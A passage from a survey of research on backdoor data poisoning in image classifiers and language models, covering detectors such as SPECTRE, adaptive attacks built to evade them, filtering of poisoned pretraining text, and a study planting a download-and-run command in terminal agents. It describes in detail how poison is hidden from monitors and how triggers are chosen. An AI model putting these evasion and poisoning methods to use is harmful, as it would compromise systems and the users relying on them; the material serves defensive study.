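| 6. Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 41.9 → 84.8 | 87.1 → 84.9 | 58.6% | 46.8% | 0.8% |
| 7. Clean-label, undistorted, 5% | 71.7 → 84.0 | 87.0 → 84.2 | 26.1% | 18.5% | 3.6% |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted, 10% | 52.1 → 84.7 | 86.9 → 84.8 | 50.6% | 44.1% | 3.4% |

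A method by Jin and colleagues also did well, like the group search. It assumes that poisoned examples do not improve performance on clean data. It brought the attack success rate below 1% on the first six attacks and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point each time. It did worse on the last two, leaving success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%.

### Why did SPECTRE fail here?

SPECTRE made little difference to any attack in the results that Khaddaj and colleagues report. This is hard to reconcile with other tests. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples in all six standard attacks they tried. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), it cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 0.8%.

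The studies differ partly in how much poison they used. Khaddaj and colleagues used 750 or 2,500 poisoned pictures in their dirty-label attacks. In their main tests, Qi and colleagues used 150, and Hayase and colleagues mostly used 62 to 500. *ASSET* varied the amount and found that SPECTRE missed 23 of 500 poisoned pictures with a patch trigger and 109 of 2,500. With 2,500, the attack still worked 34.8% of the time after retraining. *ASSET* suggests that clean and poisoned features become harder to separate as the share of poison grows.

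But SPECTRE still caught about 96% of the 2,500 pictures there, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain why it achieved nothing against 750. Khaddaj and colleagues also used a smaller network, with nine layers, while the main tests by *ASSET*, Qi and colleagues, and Hayase and colleagues used networks with 18 to 32. This could matter because SPECTRE uses only the network's latent representations of the data. Qi and colleagues also tested their own attacks on two other kinds of network, but neither was the nine-layer one, so the cause remains unknown.

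### Do real attacks give themselves away by their strength?

The general argument rules out a detector that works against every possible attack, but as Pichler and colleagues say of their own proof, a detector could still work against the attacks people actually use. An attacker usually wants to alter only a little data and still get a trigger that works nearly every time, and few natural features are that powerful.

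Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched clean language models trained on program code for natural triggers and compared them with planted ones. In models that judge whether code is defective, planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time, while natural triggers worked 3% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the error. Inputs with planted triggers formed clear clusters in the deeper layers of one model, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary code. On this evidence, planted triggers differ from natural ones in degree, and the difference is large enough for a detector to use.

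An attacker can partly choose how much a trigger differs from an ordinary feature. In one code-search example, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved code containing a hard-coded secret from sixth to second place in the results. Nobody had planted that association, and "filename" appears in 3.7% of the dataset. An attacker could strengthen an association like this instead of inventing a new one, and the poisoned examples would resemble the existing data. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a trigger must be rare, because the backdoor and the model's main task require different answers wherever it appears.

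The assumption is also harder to defend if one dataset contains several backdoors, since only one of them can be the strongest feature. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) argues that this is the realistic case when anyone can contribute data. The group search might still find several backdoors, because it pools thousands of runs from different starting points, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not mix different attacks in one dataset.

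A defender may also want to fix natural backdoors, since an attacker can exploit them. Deleting data is a poor way to do this, because removing every tennis ball from ImageNet would remove the model's ability to recognise tennis balls along with the trigger. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that further training to unlearn a known natural trigger worked, while the other defences they tried were inconsistent.

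### The price of deleting rare examples

In the settings with 1.5% poison, the defence deleted 5,000 pictures, of which at most 750 were poisoned, so at least 85% of the deleted pictures were clean. Across the eight attacks, clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, which Khaddaj and colleagues do not consider substantial.

Average accuracy probably understates the harm. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, and a few pictures of an unusual subject are the sort of group whose members depend on one another. Once the search has found the poison, it is likely to pick out such groups next. If a subject makes up 0.5% of the test pictures and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%, average accuracy drops by only 0.3 points. The paper reports accuracy over the whole test set, so its results cannot show whether this happened.

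The rule also cannot show that a dataset is clean. It deletes the top-ranked tenth of the examples even if nobody has poisoned any. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defences have a similar gap, because their designers test them only on backdoored models and do not report false alarms on clean ones. A more cautious defender could have people inspect the groups before deleting them. Several hundred pictures with the same red square would be obvious when seen together, but several hundred pictures of cats wearing hats might not be.

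### Can cheaper attribution make it practical?

Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. That is practical for CIFAR-10, but no one could train a large language model 100,000 times.

Some methods use less computation by estimating the influence of training examples without retraining. The classical method, the influence function, calculates how a model's predictions would change if one example counted very slightly more. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples, and presents simple poisoning attacks that these functions miss but the paper's corrected version detects. Saturation could make the underestimate worse. When 2,500 poisoned pictures support a backdoor that needs far fewer, each one has almost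 no influence on its own, which is the same problem that produced the score of 60.9.

Other recent work improves accuracy or cost:

- *MAGIC* (2025) calculates influence very accurately by differentiating through the entire training run, but its cost grows with the number of predictions studied. The group search needs one prediction for every training example.
- *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses that cost by estimating the full table of influences from a limited number of such calculations.
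- *Traceprop* (2026) saves compressed gradients while the model trains, which avoids the one or two extra passes over the data that standard methods make afterwards.

These advances reduce the computation needed to get the weights, but there appears to be no published test of the group search using them. Less accurate weights would also weaken the search's guarantee, which requires the trigger's lead to exceed the estimation error. The size of the table is another obstacle, because it has an entry for every pair of training examples. That is 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 and a trillion for a dataset of one million.

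Attribution works much better when the defender has seen the backdoor fire. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples for language models and, starting from a triggered prompt, identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. *Daunce* (2025) traced triggered answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini back to backdoored training examples without access to the models' weights. Results depend heavily on the method, however. In tests on the language model Qwen3-8B, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that comparing gradients recovered only 11% to 22% of the poisoned examples, compared with 10.5% for random selection. A defender investigating a known incident could use the better methods to find the rest of the poison. These methods are less useful to a defender who doesn't yet know of any trigger, because they require a triggered prompt.

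## Can an attacker make poisoned examples look typical?

Detectors such as SPECTRE did well against attacks that give every triggered example the attacker's target label. Qi and colleagues asked whether poisoned examples must separate from clean ones in the latent representation, or do so only because of how those attacks mark and label pictures. To find out, they designed two attacks that reduce the separation. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole picture, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. In both, the attacker can alter a small part of the training data but cannot influence how the victim trains the model.

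### Making the trigger ambiguous

In the red-square attack, the square alone is enough to predict the label "dog". Qi and colleagues instead leave some of the triggered pictures with their correct labels. A picture with the trigger may then be labeled "dog", "horse" or "ship", so a model that answered "dog" whenever it saw the trigger would get many training examples wrong. To fit them all, a model has to combine the trigger with details of the picture's content.

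This counteracts both suspected causes of separation. The trigger's signal cannot grow strong enough to overpower everything else, and a shortcut based on the trigger alone no longer fits the data.

The correct labels also weaken the attack, because they train the model to resist the trigger. Qi and colleagues therefore put weaker triggers in the training data than the one they later use to attack the finished model. Suppose the model adds up evidence, and the content of a typical picture contributes 4 points towards its true class. If the weak trigger has to outweigh the content of some training pictures but not others, its contribution will stay near 4. A trigger twice as strong might contribute 8 and outweigh the content of nearly every picture. Real networks don't add up evidence so neatly, but this is roughly the intuition behind the design.

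The training triggers also vary from picture to picture, which should scatter the poisoned examples instead of gathering them in one cluster. Earlier attacks used parts of this approach. Tang and colleagues used correctly labelled triggered pictures in TaCT, and a 2017 attack used fainter triggers in training so that people inspecting the data would not notice them.

### What the detectors missed

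Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch each used 150 falsely labelled pictures, the same number as the six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison in the ordinary attacks, but it removed only 6.9% of the falsely labelled pictures in Adaptive-Blend and none in Adaptive-Patch. When models were retrained on the cleaned data, the two attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively. Spectral signatures removed 13.3% of the falsely labelled pictures in Adaptive-Blend and 10.0% in Adaptive-Patch, while activation clustering and SCAn removed none. Neither attack lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than half a percentage point.

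SPECTRE removed none of the 150 poisoned pictures, probably because it picked the wrong class. It deletes about 225 pictures from the one class it ranks as most suspicious, and deleting 225 at random from the target class would have removed six or seven of the poisoned ones. If it did pick the wrong class, refining its scores within a class would not have helped.

The silhouette scores confirm that the groups had moved closer together. Adaptive-Blend scored 0.11 and Adaptive-Patch 0.09, while the six ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47. The ordinary Blend attack, which uses the same pattern as Adaptive-Blend, scored 0.26.

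Qi and colleagues checked whether the patches explained the result. When they used the same set of patches but gave every triggered picture the false label, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive versions. The results on traffic signs are less informative, because SPECTRE also missed three of the four ordinary attacks there. Some detectors' results also depended on the network. With one larger network on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks.

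### The price of hiding

Hiding the poisoned examples made Adaptive-Blend less reliable. The table shows what each part of the attack's design contributed on CIFAR-10. Every row is for an attack that used 150 falsely labelled pictures.

| Version of the attack | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
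| Weaker, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Some correct labels only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both (Adaptive-Blend) | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Both, with three times as many correctly labelled pictures | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The correct labels do most of the hiding, but on their own they cost the attacker over a third of the attack's success. The weaker training triggers recover much of that loss. Adding still more correctly labelled pictures gains the attacker little, since SPECTRE was already missing nearly everything and the backdoor itself became less reliable. (In the last row the attack did better after retraining than before, presumably because training runs differ by chance.)

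Adaptive-Patch succeeded 97.5% of the time, only 2.4 points below the ordinary small patch's 99.9%, although Qi and colleagues note that people may find patches easier to see. The 12.5-point loss in Adaptive-Blend is therefore specific to that design and doesn't show how much success attackers must generally give up for stealth.

An attacker cannot easily make up the loss by adding more poison. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of falsely labelled pictures to about 1,000, or 2% of the training set, the detectors began to work again, because with so many examples the model learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the correct labels. Using less poison in an ordinary attack is not enough to evade detection either. With only 50 poisoned pictures, ordinary Blend succeeded 69.7% of the time, but SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of those pictures.

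The poisoned pictures also remained somewhat atypical. Qi and colleagues used labels showing which pictures were poisoned to fit the flat boundary that best divided the two groups in the latent representation. The groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. Some of that difference could be chance, because any classifier can exploit accidents in the points it was fitted to. A real defender also has no such labels. But a better detector could use whatever difference is real.

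Some other defences still work against backdoors that evade latent-space detectors. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%, but it barely affected Adaptive-Blend, which still succeeded 72.4% of the time. STRIP, used to screen inputs to the finished model, caught 99% of those carrying the standard Adaptive-Patch trigger. The attacker could evade STRIP more often by switching to weaker triggers after training, but these triggers also worked less often. One that STRIP caught 35% of the time worked 59.7% of the time, and one that it caught 5.3% of the time worked 25.6% of the time.

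### Attackers who control training

An attacker who runs the training can optimise directly for matching representations. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, add a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to tell from the latent representation whether an input contains the trigger. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to reduce its own errors, while the backdoored model minimises

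loss = (loss on the labels) − λ · (discriminator's loss),

where λ sets how much weight hiding receives. The minus sign rewards the model for confusing the discriminator. If training succeeds, poisoned and clean inputs have nearly the same distribution in the latent representation, and the attacker has not had to guess which statistic the defender will compute.

After ordinary training on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean pictures almost perfectly. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one, was 0.998 on one network. Training with the discriminator reduced it to 0.0006. The attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the researchers deleted the more heavily poisoned cluster and retrained.

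Spectral signatures did no better. The filter deleted nearly half of the target class, so deleting pictures at random would have left just over half of the poisoned ones. The filter left 47% of them on one network and 63% on another. After retraining, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on both networks, compared with 1.5% and 1.1% when the attacker had trained in the ordinary way.

These attacks used about 2,240 poisoned pictures in the target class, roughly 15 times as many as the attacks by Qi and colleagues. An attacker who controls training can evidently avoid detection with an amount of poison that would expose an attacker who controls only the data.

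However, the hiding comes from how the model was trained, not from the pictures. In Tan and Shokri's tests, the defender takes the latent representations from the attacker's model. A defender who also has the data could train a new model without the discriminator and run the detector on that. In the same study, spectral signatures removed about 98% of the poison on CIFAR-10 when the model was trained in this ordinary way. This remedy fails if the attacker has tampered with the defender's training code, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, because the new training run would also include the term that hides the poison.

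*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its defence trains a model so that poisoned and clean features go through different branches. The researchers tested it against poisoned pictures optimised so that their features resembled those of clean ones. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 80.84% of the time, but accuracy on clean pictures was 75.58%, low enough to make a user suspicious. Training with the defence cut the success rate to 1.90% and raised clean accuracy to 90.03%. The researchers say the success rate fell because stealth produced by a special loss transfers poorly to a model trained without that loss.

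### Detectors built in reply

Several of the researchers behind the adaptive attacks soon proposed a way to detect them. Their method, Confusion Training (*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*), does not depend on poisoned and clean images separating on their own. On CIFAR-10, it found 96.0% of the poisoned images in the Adaptive-Patch attack and 96.2% in Adaptive-Blend, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean images. Retraining then reduced the attacks' success rates to 1.4% and 2.2%, respectively.

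The method used 2,000 trusted pictures. With 250, it still found 84.3% and 92.7% of the poisoned examples but wrongly flagged around a fifth of the clean data. It was also unstable on two of the four network designs the researchers tried.

In the same study, SPECTRE did better with a network about 40 times larger than the one in the original tests, finding 77.8% of the poison in Adaptive-Patch and 90.2% in Adaptive-Blend. Adaptive-Blend's poisoned examples were much more clearly separated from clean ones in the larger network. SPECTRE also deleted about four times as much clean data in this test, which may explain part of the improvement. On traffic signs, SPECTRE found none of the poison from either attack, even with the larger network.

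Some later detection successes are less impressive than they look because the attacker used so much poison. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced AGPD, a detector based on how the model's output responds to changes in its activations. AGPD found 89.3% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.33% of the clean data. But SCAn, which had found nothing in the original tests, found 99.2% here. The reported detection and error rates imply that the attacker poisoned a tenth of the training set, far above the 2% at which Qi and colleagues found that their attacks were no longer stealthy.

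*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) improves existing detectors by changing how the defender trains the model that the detectors examine. The training method favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, which tends to strengthen the activations that the trigger causes. Against Adaptive-Blend, this cut SCAn's false positive rate from 13.5% to practically zero, while SCAn still found 97.6% of the poisoned examples. The reported rates imply that about 5% of this training set was poisoned.

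Yang and colleagues poisoned less of the data, 1% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.3% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows the share of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned examples that six of their nine detectors found, with the share of clean data wrongly flagged in brackets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 98.6% (3.6%) | 99.8% (0.6%) | 98.7% (0.3%) |
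| AGPD | 97.0% (0.2%) | 94.2% (1.1%) | 97.7% (33.4%) |
| Confusion Training | 0% (5.6%) | 98.6% (0.4%) | 85.0% (3.9%) |
| SPECTRE, given the target class and amount of poison | 83.4% (0.2%) | 17.2% (0.8%) | 56.0% (0.1%) |
| PSBD | 90.4% (21.5%) | 9.6% (1.2%) | 3.0% (3.6%) |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 64.0% (5.0%) | 78.6% (5.1%) | 29.3% (5.0%) |

Only SCR, the researchers' own method, did well on all three datasets. AGPD found nearly as much poison but flagged a third of the clean data on Tiny ImageNet. Confusion Training found none of the poison on CIFAR-10, although its designers reported finding 96.2%. Yang and colleagues gave it 300 trusted pictures instead of the default 2,000, but its designers had found 92.7% of the poison with only 250. The method may be sensitive to the network or the training settings. Whatever the cause, a defender should not rely on one published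 detection rate.

On CIFAR-10, SCR flagged about 493 of the 500 poisoned pictures but also roughly 1,770 clean ones. If the clean ones all came from the target class, SCR flagged about a third of that class's clean pictures. Across all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class after retraining averaged 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned pictures.

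A defender can also look for triggers after training, as inputs arrive. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, follow each input through the layers of the network. At layer l they rank a set of reference pictures by how close they are to the input, and record the rank K of the closest one from the class that the model predicts. The input's total movement is

Σ | Kₗ₊₁ − Kₗ |, summed over the layers.

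The detector compares each input only with clean examples of its predicted class, and gives more weight to layers where that class stands apart from the others. A real dog tends to stay close to other dogs in every layer. A horse with a trigger has to move from the horses to the dogs, so its total distance from the dogs is usually larger, even if it ends up among them in the last layers.

On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of triggered inputs caught) of 93.7% on Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% on Adaptive-Patch. Its earlier version scored 69.4% and 79.3%, and STRIP scored 8.2% and 1.9%. The defender needs 200 clean examples of each class. Half of the test inputs contained triggers. Judging by the Adaptive-Blend figures, the detector caught about 93% of these and wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean inputs. If only one input in a thousand contained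 a trigger, more than 98% of the flagged inputs would be clean.

### How hard has anyone attacked the new detectors?

Designers now commonly test a detector against attacks designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues built such an attack against SCR, and *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* discusses others against Confusion Training. However, the people running these tests want the detector to succeed, and the attacks differ in how directly they target what it measures.

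Mo and colleagues strengthened the attacks with a further trick, making one trigger lead to different labels depending on the original class or the trigger's strength. When the attacker combined all the tricks, TED-LaST's F1 score fell to 87.9% on CIFAR-10. These attacks make the backdoor more complicated, but they do not directly minimise the movement between layers that TED-LaST measures. They would also be an awkward test for SCR, which assumes a single target class.

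*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) constructs an attack that more directly targets its own assumption that a backdoor's features differ from the natural features of the target class. The attack uses parts of a dog's face as the trigger for the label "dog", varying the part from picture to picture. The trigger therefore consists of features that the model already needs to recognise real dogs.

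*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) adapts the idea behind Adaptive-Blend to a clean-label attack, with fainter and partly masked triggers on 5% of the data. The defence missed many poisoned pictures, but these mostly had weak triggers, and it caught most of those with strong ones. That should help the defender, since the model learns less from weak triggers. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because Adaptive-Blend plants weak triggers in training and uses a stronger one later.

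## Can poisoned documents be filtered out of a language model's training text?

Most of the image detectors need a model already trained on the poisoned data. Language model developers could train one on a small fine-tuning set, but pretraining a large model just to inspect its data would be extremely expensive, so for pretraining they mostly have to judge the text itself. Their usual filters remove spam, fragments and duplicates, and developers worried about backdoors can add others.

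### What a filter can find in the text

The easiest triggers to find are strings that almost never occur in ordinary writing. Early attacks inserted tokens such as "cf" and "mn", according to *GradSentry* (2026), and a defender can find these by comparing word frequencies in the suspect data with those in a trusted collection. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested this method on a backdoor triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick", and the filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. Word counts are less useful when the trigger is a style, a sentence structure or an ordinary word. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) used common adjectives as triggers, and a classifier built to detect gibberish flagged only 4% to 6% of the prompts that contained them.

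A more general filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Perplexity is calculated from the average negative log-probability of all the tokens in a text, so a long document can hide a short trigger. Suppose this value is 3 for an ordinary token and 12 for each token of a ten-token trigger. In a 30-token prompt containing the trigger, the average is 6 and the perplexity is about 400, compared with 20 for ordinary text. In a 1,000-token document containing the same trigger, the average is 3.09 and the perplexity is only 22. Some methods that *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes avoid this problem by measuring how much each word affects the perplexity, which takes more computation.

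Poisoned text can also be more predictable than clean text. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned fine-tuning data for three tasks. In one, classifying the sentiment of tweets, the trigger was any AI-related content, and the poisoned tweets had a median perplexity of 59, against 233 for clean ones. A filter that flagged high perplexity, set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the other two. Flagging 5% of the data at random would have caught more. Flagging low perplexity would have worked quite well on two of the tasks, but a defender would have to know in advance to look for it, and would also delete the most fluent clean text.

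Developers already remove repeated text, which catches attackers careless enough to reuse it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that website owners use to feed false or meaningless pages to AI companies' crawlers. One homemade tool reused a small pool of pages, so removing duplicates cut its 179 pages in a public web archive to 55. Another, called Poison Fountain, writes a new page for every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different. These tools spread errors and nonsense rather than backdoors, but an attacker could vary backdoor documents in the same way.

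Chat formatting is another possible sign of poisoning, because some poison imitates a conversation and labels the user's and the assistant's turns. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the labels matter. They pretrained models on questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, labelled poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, and unlabelled poison by 18.2. After fine-tuning on clean data, the effects were +2.6 and −0.3 points respectively. An attacker could therefore drop the labels and lose little of the initial effect, but the effect might then not survive fine-tuning.

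Finally, a developer can ask a language model to judge whether each document is suspicious. One such judge also caught all the "BadMagick" poison but wrongly flagged 6% of clean examples. This method is less useful when nothing in the text looks wrong. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a judge and three text anomaly detectors on poisoned fine-tuning examples that resembled ordinary ones on the same subject, and most configurations found no poison. Checking facts is harder still. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

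Published filters respond mainly to format. Zhang and colleagues ran four public filtering pipelines on examples from three known poisoning attacks, and the pass rates for poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Perplexity filtering removed some examples with a rare-word trigger, but the published pipelines don't include it. Punctuation mattered much more. In one test, 91.9% of meaningless generated pages passed the pipeline behind FineWeb, a large public dataset of web text, but only 16.4% passed when the paragraphs lacked final punctuation.

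### When a fixed number of documents is enough

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, which changes what a filter must achieve. Their largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet the backdoor appeared at a similar point in training. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

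A filter that relies on poison being a noticeable share of the data therefore gets weaker as datasets grow. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If they made up the same shares of documents, Tran and colleagues' proven guarantee for spectral signatures would require the poisoned and clean averages to be about 410σ apart for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest. Smaller gaps may be enough in practice, but detection still gets harder as clean text is added. A filter that can recognise poison in a single document avoids this problem but still needs an extremely low false alarm rate.

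An attacker can also publish extra documents to make up for those that a filter removes. If it removes 99%, getting 250 through takes 25,000. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through in practice if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They used pages from Common Crawl, the public archive from which many training sets are made, and simulated the comments instead of posting them. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters:

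0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, or only about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. The filters removed most pages, but apparently not because of the poison, since pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents should not be applied too widely. The inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while each poisoned document in the main experiments of Souly and colleagues contained at least 400 random tokens, which a perplexity filter should easily catch. Their payload was also very simple, and they measured it without putting the pretrained models through realistic safety training.

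### Planting a harmful command in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload and followed it through the later stages of training. Their models were agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and immediately runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one memorised command lets them run almost anything on the victim's machine.

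The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up at most 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained the models on clean data only. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models terminal commands, general skills and safe answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to terminal tasks.

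The study compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitates conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. The attacker does not know which chat format the developer will use, so these conversations came in 32 public formats, none of which was the one used later. The other states in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. For example, a programmer's note about a routine repair mentions in passing that a certain file path now calls for the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents on thousands of technical topics and in many styles, from forum answers to manual pages.

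There were also two triggers. The rare one was a run of ten unusual full stops from East Asian typography, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary one was any file path containing the folder name "anthropic". Such a path could already exist on the victim's computer, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after training.

The table gives attack success rates after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs. In the first three columns of figures, an attack succeeds on a prompt if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The last column gives the share of individual answers that contain it.

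| Poison and trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule, ordinary path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Stated rule, rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Imitated conversation, ordinary path | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Imitated conversation, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produces the command makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on any one request. If every prompt with the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% of them would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts.

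The later training stages barely changed the strongest backdoor. For the 4B model with stated rules and the ordinary path, the 32-sample success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, while the single-answer rates were 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9%. With the rare string, the 32-sample rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the stated rule becomes something like a belief, which clean training on other tasks does not contradict.

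On 300 ordinary command requests, the poisoned models produced the harmful command in 0.0% of answers at every stage after pretraining. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on standard ability tests. Paths that had never appeared in the poison worked as triggers as well as paths that had, so the models had learned a general pattern instead of a list of paths.

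The comparison between the two triggers is not entirely fair because they were tested on different kinds of request. The prompts with the ordinary path were setup requests, and one published example asks the agent to use a "remote setup script", which already invites a download. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore partly reflect the kind of request. The controls also did not include the same setup requests with a different path, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary trigger's success depends on the word "anthropic".

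### Would a filter have caught it?

Hu and colleagues did not test a filter. They added their documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so they assumed that the poison would get through. They argue that filtering would be difficult because the stated rules have no chat formatting, the ordinary path is not a rare string, and the poison is a tiny share of the data.

Every poisoned document had to contain the harmful command, which included the attacker's web address. In the smaller tests, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the tokens, so 0.1% must have been about half a million documents. A defender could list the web addresses that appear most often in download-and-run commands and check the unfamiliar ones. Legitimate installation commands are also repeated all over the web, but a person would have to check only the addresses, not the documents. An attacker could avoid this by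 spreading the poison across many addresses, though it is unknown how much that would weaken the backdoor.

Using fewer documents would also make the poison harder to notice, but it greatly weakened the attack. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4B model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual answers. With 250 documents, which had been enough to make models produce gibberish, none of the five configurations tested succeeded even once after the clean training. Each result comes from a single training run, and at the full dose the attack worked more often on larger models, so a much larger model might need less poison.

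As a more practical defence, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Requiring human approval to run downloaded scripts would work regardless of the trigger or how the poison entered the data.

### Poison with no suspicious documents

Some poisoned documents, unlike those in that attack, have no visible payload. Draganov and colleagues instructed one model to love a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions concisely. They deleted every answer that appeared to refer to the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models often named the target when asked for their favourite president or country, even though the answers they were trained on look like short, harmless replies.

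The filters that had caught all the "BadMagick" examples flagged at most 5.8% of this poison, about the same rate as for clean data. One of these filters was a language-model judge that had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked. After filtering by this judge, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time, compared with 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed, but this is weak evidence against those methods, because all the examples were poisoned, which left no clean majority for comparison.

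This main version has no trigger. The researchers also made a backdoored version in which mentioning Reagan made models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. It also survived the informed judge, but half of its training data was poisoned. In a separate test without a trigger, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. Because the share matters, the method is more plausible for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset than for someone who posts a few pages on the web.

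### Rewriting, loss and the source of the text

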